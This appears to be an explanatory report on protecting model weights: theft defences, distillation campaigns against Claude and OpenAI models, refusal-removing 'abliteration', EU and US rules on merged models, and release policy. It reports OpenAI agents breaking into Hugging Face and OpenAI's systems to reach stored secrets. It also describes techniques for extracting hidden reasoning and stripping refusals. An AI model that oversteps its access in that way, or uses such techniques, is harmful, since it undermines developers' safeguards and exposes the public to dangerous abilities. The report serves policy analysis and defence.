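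Huawei's reply doesn't settle the matter either, because the company could have trained the model on its own chips whether it started from random weights or from Qwen's.

Both models' weights are public, so an investigator could get better evidence by using the second test by Zhu and colleagues to compare the units in Qwen's feed-forward layers with those in Pangu's experts. A clear match would be very hard to explain by similar training methods. Finding no match would be less conclusive, because Huawei reports training on 13 trillion tokens, about 17 times as many as the longest further training in those tests. Huawei could also publish checkpoints from the very beginning of training, which would show whether the weights started random.

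## Keeping weights from being stolen or imitated

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets others use the model only through an interface, such as a chat page or an API (a connection that customers' software uses to send text and receive answers). While the weights stay private, nobody outside the company can merge the model, graft parts of it into another or remove its refusals by fine-tuning. An outsider who wants its abilities has to steal the weights or train another model to imitate its answers.

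### What an interface withholds

Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model by uploading examples. The developer runs the training, can screen the examples, and keeps the resulting weights on its own servers, so the customer can't add the update to a different model.

The developer can also watch how people use the model, replace it with a corrected version and withdraw access. A company that was evidently OpenAI told VentureBeat that it offers its most capable models through an API to keep the weights and source code under control. This control depends on how well the developer knows its customers, because someone with a false identity or a stolen access key gets the same answers as anyone else until the developer notices.

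Researchers have shown that if an API returns detailed probabilities for each token as well as text, outsiders can work out a small part of the weights near the model's output. Developers have since restricted access to these probabilities, and the known methods leave nearly all of a large model's weights hidden.

### Security levels and protective measures

In 2024, RAND published the founding framework for protecting weights against theft. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 distinct ways to attack. It also estimates how feasible each one is for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. Five security levels describe whom a system should be able to keep out:

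| Level | Attackers the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | The same states' top-priority operations |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins to turn the highest security level into requirements for data centres. It assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. It also calls for standards that developers can update and that disrupt their work as little as possible, since strict security slows research.

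A thief needs only one badly guarded copy, so developers can reduce the risk by keeping few copies and limiting who can reach them. A system may require two employees to approve any access to the weights, so that a single dishonest or deceived person can't take them. But developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker expects them to move the files into data centres.

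Another measure limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A model's ordinary answers are tiny compared with its weight file, so a limit of 10 megabits per second would let through roughly 300,000 tokens of text per second, but copying out a 568-gigabyte weight file would take more than five days. That delay gives the developer time to notice the theft. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, and a patient thief could shrink the file by quantisation and hide it in normal traffic.

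Encryption protects a file on a disk or in transit, but a processor has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. With confidential computing, the processor keeps the decrypted weights in a protected area that other software on the machine can't read, and it receives the decryption key only after proving that it is running approved software. A flaw in the processor or in the approved software can still expose the weights.

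When Anthropic raised its security standard in May 2025, it announced limits on outgoing data and a two-person rule for access to weights. It designed the standard mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, which leaves out the attackers in SL4 and SL5. Developers don't publicly state which level they have reached, according to the FAR.AI talk, so outsiders have little basis for judging how well a model is protected.

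### Known leaks

The confirmed leaks mostly involve smaller companies or weights that the developer had already shared. In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and images, and its image model soon spread online. Because the model was based on Stable Diffusion, whose weights are public, many hobbyists were able to merge the leaked weights with other Stable Diffusion fine-tunes.

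The weights of Meta's first Llama models appeared online in March 2023, about a week after the company began offering them to approved researchers. Mistral's Miqu-70B leaked in January 2024 through an employee of an early customer. Neither leak required anyone to break into the developer's systems.

International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, which had broken into Hugging Face, also broke into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. In computing, secrets are usually passwords and access keys, which an intruder could use to reach more valuable files.

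No leading developer seems to have confirmed a theft of its closed weights. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because copying leaves the original file in place and a successful thief has good reasons to keep quiet.

### How imitators learn from a closed model

To distil a closed model, an imitator sends it many prompts, discards the bad answers and fine-tunes its own model on the rest. It can also have the closed model grade answers from the imitator's model, and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

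Distillation works better when the student model trains on the teacher model's reasoning as well as its final answers. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the reasoning behind it can contain hundreds of steps for the student to learn from. Developers therefore often hide the full reasoning and show customers a summary.

Imitators have found ways around this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before every answer, and requests to "translate" earlier reasoning into other languages. One company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different approach, then used the few techniques that worked in a larger campaign.

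A more elaborate method exploited the coded references that Claude returned in place of its full reasoning. These references let Anthropic's servers look up the reasoning later in a long conversation. The imitators saved a reference, opened a new conversation and got Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) reports that operators manipulated the company's models into reproducing protected reasoning without breaking any encryption or entering a database.

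### Campaigns that developers described in 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

Anthropic's September report gives much larger numbers. The daily averages below assume that each count covers the whole of the stated period:

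| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Lawfare reports that Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two figures can't be added together. Either the campaign accelerated sharply after early June or Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

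These counts overstate the amount of training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba and Zhipu also used Claude for ordinary development work, such as building training environments and scoring data.

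Someone can imitate a model without having an account with its developer. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which got them from apps and services that relayed people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax allegedly set up a shell company that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to collect the conversations. Banning suspicious accounts won't recover transcripts that a reseller has already saved.

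OpenAI's case was far smaller. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 extraction requests from 4,000 accounts. A request for hidden reasoning may be more useful to an imitator than an ordinary exchange, so the number of requests alone doesn't show how much the campaign gained.

### The evidence and the replies

Anthropic based its February accusations on IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic has published only descriptions of this evidence, which would be strong if outsiders could examine it. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the cases to argue for export controls. Johnson (2026)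 points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for its claim about Moonshot.

The US government has endorsed the accusations. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), an advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. Some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both were released later. For Moonshot, it lists gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without an account. These errors make the advisory less useful as independent confirmation, though they don't refute the main accusation.

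DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made no official statement by the day after Anthropic's February announcement, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026). In July, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after their American rivals for distillation to explain them.

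That last argument is weak, because collecting answers can begin as soon as a model is available. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers around the world use. This is true, and Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate, but it complains of fake accounts, stolen payment details and breaches of its terms of service.

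### How much ability passes to the imitator

The best measurements of how well distillation works come from developers that distil their own models. In 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples made with R1, its much larger reasoning model. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6 percent of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model by large-scale reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, the model solved 47.0 percent.

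The student therefore came close to its teacher in competition mathematics, using fewer examples than the number of exchanges DeepSeek reportedly had with Claude each day in July 2026. However, DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning and had time to select the best examples. Improving a student in one field can also make it worse in others, as Xie and colleagues found with their smallest student.

Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. It says the research also found that distilling a frontier model can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, a developer can't stop a dangerous ability from being copied just by filtering answers about it, because general reasoning carries over to many fields.

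Nobody outside the accused companies knows how much of their models' performance comes from distillation. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers saw no evidence for the claims about that model, and that some pointed to its technical innovations. Those innovations don't rule out distillation, since a company can have good ideas of its own and also train on a rival's answers. Measuring how much distillation contributed would require training the model with and without the harvested data, which only the company could do.

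### Making imitation harder

Developers look for coordinated patterns across accounts, because each request may look innocent by itself. A prompt asking Claude to act as a data analyst is normal unless hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. When Anthropic finds such a pattern, it blocks the requests, bans the accounts, and requires some suspicious customers to prove their identity. Imitators respond by replacing the accounts. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. One reseller's network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed imitators' requests with those of unrelated customers.

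Developers can also make a model's answers less useful for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and newer versions stop new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract that reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected imitators. This could spoil their training data without alerting them, but a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing why.

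Refusals offer some protection too, since an imitator can't train on answers that the model won't give. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect examples of Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. One model's safeguards therefore don't stop an imitator who can collect examples from another sufficiently capable model with weaker safeguards.

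### Stolen, distilled and released models compared

| | Stolen copy | Distilled imitation | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Everything in the weights | Some of the abilities, in a different model | Everything in the released weights |
| Cost to the recipient | A successful theft, then hardware to run the model | Access to many answers, a base model and a training run | A download, then hardware to run the model |
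| Refusals | Included, but easy to remove | Depend on the imitator's own training | Included, but easy to remove |
| Can merge with | Fine-tunes of the same base model | Relatives of the student | Fine-tunes of the same base model |
| Reversibility | None once the thief has a safe copy | The developer can stop further collection only | None |

A thief gets the whole model at once, and the developer may never learn of the theft. Distillation takes longer and gives the developer a chance to interrupt it, but the developer can't remove what the student model has already learned. An open release is as irreversible as a theft, but the developer chooses what to include and can test the model first.

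Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards don't transfer to a distilled model. Filters and account checks certainly don't transfer, because they run on Anthropic's servers. A distilled model could learn to refuse from examples of Claude refusing, but someone copying Claude for its useful skills is likely to discard those examples and would have to add their own safety training.

Distillation can also carry a closed model's abilities into open-weight models, which people can copy and merge. Anthropic says Alibaba trained Qwen3.5, among other models, on Claude's reasoning. Several Qwen3.5 models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and merge whatever they learned from Claude into related models, without access to Claude's weights.

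## Rules for releasing and modifying model weights

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can take down its own download page, but copies that others have already downloaded keep working. Control then depends on other parties, such as the sites that host copies, the companies that rent out processors to run them, and anyone who modifies the model and offers the result to others. Under most AI laws, who is regulated depends on how much computation went into training a model. Merging and grafting take almost no computation, so people who do them usually fall outside these laws.

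### Who can act after a release

In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models that imitate real people. It acted under pressure from payment processors, because people had used the site to make pornography of others without their consent. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised an archiving effort on Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. A platform can stop downloads from its own site, but anyone who already has a copy of a model can upload it elsewhere.

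Cloud providers have some control over the largest models, because few people own the processors needed to run them. A provider can close a customer's account, but first it has to know what the customer is running. A checksum would identify an exact copy of a known model but not a modified one. Comparing the weights would catch most modified copies, but the provider would have to inspect files that customers pay it partly to keep private.

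A licensor can sue a company that breaks its terms if it can identify the company and show which model the company used. The European Commission can require a developer to recall a model from the EU market, and since August 2026 it can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would end the official supply of an open-weight model in the EU but would not affect the copies people already have.

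### When the EU treats a modifier as a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

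In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) explained when a person who modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too. This happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses the amount of training computation, C:

C_modification > C_original / 3

A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

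A modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier also takes on the extra duties for such models. The threshold applies only to modifiers other than the original provider. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however long it lasts.

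The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### How little computation a merge uses

The Commission's rules for modifiers don't mention merging. To see how the one-third test would apply, take a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. The guidelines give a standard approximation for the training computation of such a model:

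C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The result is 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so a modifier who uses more than 2.4 × 10²³ becomes a provider. Averaging two fine-tunes of this model takes one addition and one multiplication for each weight, or 16 billion operations in all.

| Modification | Operations | Share of the one-third line |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging two fine-tunes | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1 part in 15 trillion |
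| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1 part in 50,000 |
| Twelve such fine-tunes and their merge | 5.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 part in 4,200 |
| Further training on 750 billion tokens | 3.6 × 10²² | 15 percent |
| Further training on 5 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | 100 percent |

Even if whoever merges the models must count the training of all twelve fine-tunes, the total is still thousands of times below the one-third line. Adding an update that removes a model's refusals takes about as few operations as adding one for mathematics, so a test based on computation can't distinguish the two. The Commission could in principle still decide that removing refusals significantly changes a model's systemic risk, because the one-third line is only an indication. Its FAQ gives little sign of this, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and naming the one-third line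 as the test.

An annex to the guidelines does cover merging, but its rule has the most effect on the merges least likely to be useful. A merged model's training computation must include the computation used to train all the models it combines, and this total determines whether it passes the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Two models pretrained separately with 6 × 10²⁴ operations each would total 1.2 × 10²⁵ and cross the threshold, although their merge would hardly work. Merging two fine-tunes of the same base model barely raises the total, because their shared pretraining presumably counts only once.

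It's unclear whether the annex also affects the one-third test. If someone merges model B into model A and all the computation behind B counts as part of the modification, B's pretraining alone would put the merge far over the threshold, and almost everyone who merges models would become a provider. The Commission can hardly intend this, because it says its approach spares the vast majority of developers who build on existing models. The Act covers only models that someone supplies in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, so a hobbyist who shares a merge may be outside it.

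The rules treat distillation more leniently than merging. A developer must count the computation used to generate private training examples, including those it discards, but not the computation used to train the teacher model.

If a modifier stays below the threshold, the original provider remains responsible for the model. The guidelines justify the threshold partly by saying that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider of a model with systemic risk should consider smaller modifications before release, including those that remove refusals. The Commission also does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model from the systemic-risk category.

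### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, defined as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law regulates those who "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The model in the example above used less than 1 percent of 10²⁶ operations, so neither it nor any ordinary merge of its fine-tunes would count as a frontier model.

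It is less clear how the statute applies to a merge of much larger models. A model's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". If an open-weight model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a merge of two of its fine-tunes could arguably be a frontier model as well. But whoever made the merge would probably not be a frontier developer, since averaging two files hardly counts as training, and the definition also depends on how much computing power that person has used or intends to use.

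The law's drafters anticipated some of these difficulties. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the factors for reviewing the law's definitions, including input from the open-source community, how complex it is to determine whether a person or model is covered, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its original version also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but lawmakers removed this in March 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The definition of a frontier model is now almost identical to California's. It refers to modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" but doesn't mention merging, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and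 Education (RAISE)*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says that a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model. This law too, therefore, probably wouldn't cover someone who only merges downloaded models, or someone who distils a frontier model using less than 10²⁶ operations of their own.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could check how a large company tested a model before releasing its weights. A hobbyist or small company that later merges those weights would not need an audit, because it is not a large frontier developer.

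In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary scheme for safety checks before a model's release. *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), from the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒, reports that the scheme doesn't cover open-source models and that no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models.

### Export controls on weights

The United States briefly had an export control specifically for model weights. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Under the rule, exporters needed a licence to send most countries the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not apply to published weights, because anyone abroad could already download them.

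Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The same day, it warned that exporters might need a licence to supply chips or computing services if they knew a customer would use them to train models for weapons of mass destruction or for Chinese military intelligence. No later rule seems to have restored a specific control on weights, so as of December 2026 American export controls on AI still apply mainly to chips.

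The withdrawn rule would have done little about merging or grafting, because outsiders do both with published weights. It could have stopped an American company from moving a closed model to a data centre in a country the government considers unsafe. It could not have stopped thieves, who would ignore the licence requirement, or people who imitate a model without receiving its weights.

### What licences can require

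A licence can forbid certain uses of a model, require credit to its developer or make anyone who shares a modified version keep the same terms. EU law exempts providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence from preparing technical documentation and, if they are outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

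To qualify, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require a separate agreement from companies with a very large number of users. Meta's Llama licences have required such an agreement. Developers may still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups.

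A merged model is subject to the conditions on all of its source models. If one of five source models allows only research use, whoever publishes the merge can't properly offer it for commercial use, and may also lose the European exemption. Licence labels often change between parent and child models, so the person doing the merge may not know about the restriction.

Licence terms are difficult to enforce even when they are clear, because whoever broke them may be an anonymous uploader in another country. Many countries also haven't settled whether copyright protects weights, since a training program and not a human author produces the numbers. If copyright doesn't protect them, the licence may bind only people who agreed to it as a contract, and someone who gets the file from another person may not have agreed to it.

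### Models without safeguards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face can remove a model within minutes, and it hosts so many open-weight models that its decisions matter more than any other site's. It has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, announced the $12.9 billion purchase in September 2026 and promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer.

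Hugging Face's content policy prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company can also restrict a model that breaks no specific rule, after assessing it individually.

In November, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) examined how the company applies this policy to models without safeguards. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Abliteration is a way to remove refusals by finding the direction in a model's activations that leads it to refuse and editing the weights so that they no longer produce that direction. Heretic is a program that automates this.

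In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model that was labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. It left up other models by the same uploader, including another abliterated GLM-5.3 that users can download after accepting some conditions. It also left up a GLM-5.3 derivative from a different account, whose makers describe it as built for offensive cybersecurity and say they have tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it removed one such model and left others.

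The policy depends on what a model is designed for, which is hard to tell from its weights. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals just "turns a model into an answering machine". Security staff have legitimate reasons to want a model without refusals, for example to test their own systems. If the platform judges purpose mainly by the name and description, an uploader can comply by changing that text without changing the weights.

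Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, said that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the result to everyone is a different matter. A takedown is therefore most useful against people who lack the skill or patience to make such a model. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, abliteration has uncertain results on the largest models and often makes them perform worse, so a well-made version is more useful to an attacker than the simplicity of the idea suggests.

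Image models raise a similar problem. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that the European watchdog AI Forensics tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face and found that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request. AI Forensics also found that only 3 percent of the tools it examined had any moderation.

Some companies sell access to such models openly. Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, offers a version of GLM-5.3 for offensive cybersecurity and other work that most models refuse, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The company has kept a few limits, such as a ban on sexual content involving children. A government could regulate a company like this far more easily than thousands of anonymous uploaders, because the company has an address, customers and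 suppliers.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

The case for restricting open releases depends partly on how soon open-weight models match the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

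The lag in cybersecurity seems to be longer. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months in July, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). In October the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months. All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. The leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so open-weight models are further behind the best existing model than these figures show.

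If a closed model gains a dangerous ability today, an open-weight model may have it within about half a year, without the closed model's filters and account checks.

### Whether to restrict release

The best evidence for restricting release comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in all the major operating systems and browsers. In September Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a Z.ai model that anyone can download. GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts, which matters because many people are slow to install updates. In a separate test, a version without its safety training complied with every harmful request. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, but others can repeat its tests of GLM-5.3 because the weights are public.

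Not every developer tests for such dangers before release. DeepSeek appeared to have done no safety testing before publishing its V3.2 model in late 2025, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

A national ban would not affect most of the leading open-weight models, because they come from China. Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese open language models by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American ones. Download counts overstate the number of users because they include automated and repeated requests, but Lambert and Brand found the same trend in how much text people generate with each country's models.

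Hedlin concludes that the United States should build better open-weight models instead of banning them. He proposes that the government promise to buy models that meet set safety and performance standards, prefer them for agencies that need to customise or host their own, and encourage closed developers to sell the right to distil their models. He also argues that China will take American proposals for joint safety rules more seriously if the rules would bind American models too. Safer American models may not displace dangerous ones, however, because users who want a model without safeguards can still choose a Chinese one or strip the safeguards from an American one, unless developers find a lasting way to remove dangerous abilities.

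The argument from research has firmer support. Outsiders could not have measured how merging affects refusals, or how quickly a model relearns biology that was removed from it, without weights they could download and change. Open weights also let a hospital or a bank run a model on its own machines and keep its data private. Thinking Machines adds that, without strong open models, only a few companies may have the skill to train and deploy AI. Huang makes a similar case for spreading AI leadership widely. NVIDIA profits when more people run their own models, because they need processors, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

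Defenders can also use open-weight models. Help Net Security reports that NVIDIA and other technology companies formed an alliance to promote these models for cyber defence, days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. A company can run an open-weight model on confidential code without sending the code to anyone else, which is an advantage over a closed model. Attackers get the same privacy, and no one has measured which side gains more.

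### Staged release and resilience

Thinking Machines proposes releasing a model in stages, as a middle course between withholding it and publishing it immediately. The developer first offers the model through a monitored API, then lets customers fine-tune it on the developer's servers, and gives vetted defenders early access. At each stage, the developer chooses the most open option that the evidence supports. If tests or early users reveal a serious danger, the developer can still withdraw the model. The stages have to be short, or defenders will be studying a model that others have already surpassed.

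Deciding what counts as enough evidence is difficult. Thinking Machines judged Inkling by whether it would add much risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model that is no more dangerous than those already available protects hardly anyone. But if every developer uses this comparison, each release raises the baseline for the next, and small increases in risk can add up to a large one that no developer had to justify. A fixed limit would avoid this, but only if developers in several countries kept to it. One such limit would be a level of success at writing attacks above which nobody releases weights.

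Staged release also doesn't reduce the risk from models that other companies publish. Investing in resilience makes attacks less harmful whichever model the attacker uses. Once a company has repaired a flaw in its software, no AI system can exploit it. Thinking Machines recommends helping organisations to patch early and catch attacks in progress, and supporting research on AI tools for defence.

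The half-year lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders useful time against cyberattacks, but it is much less help against a disease. A browser maker can send a fix to most of its users within days, though hospitals and power companies may run old software for years because replacing it would interrupt their work. Biological defences take longer still, since new vaccines need trials and factories.
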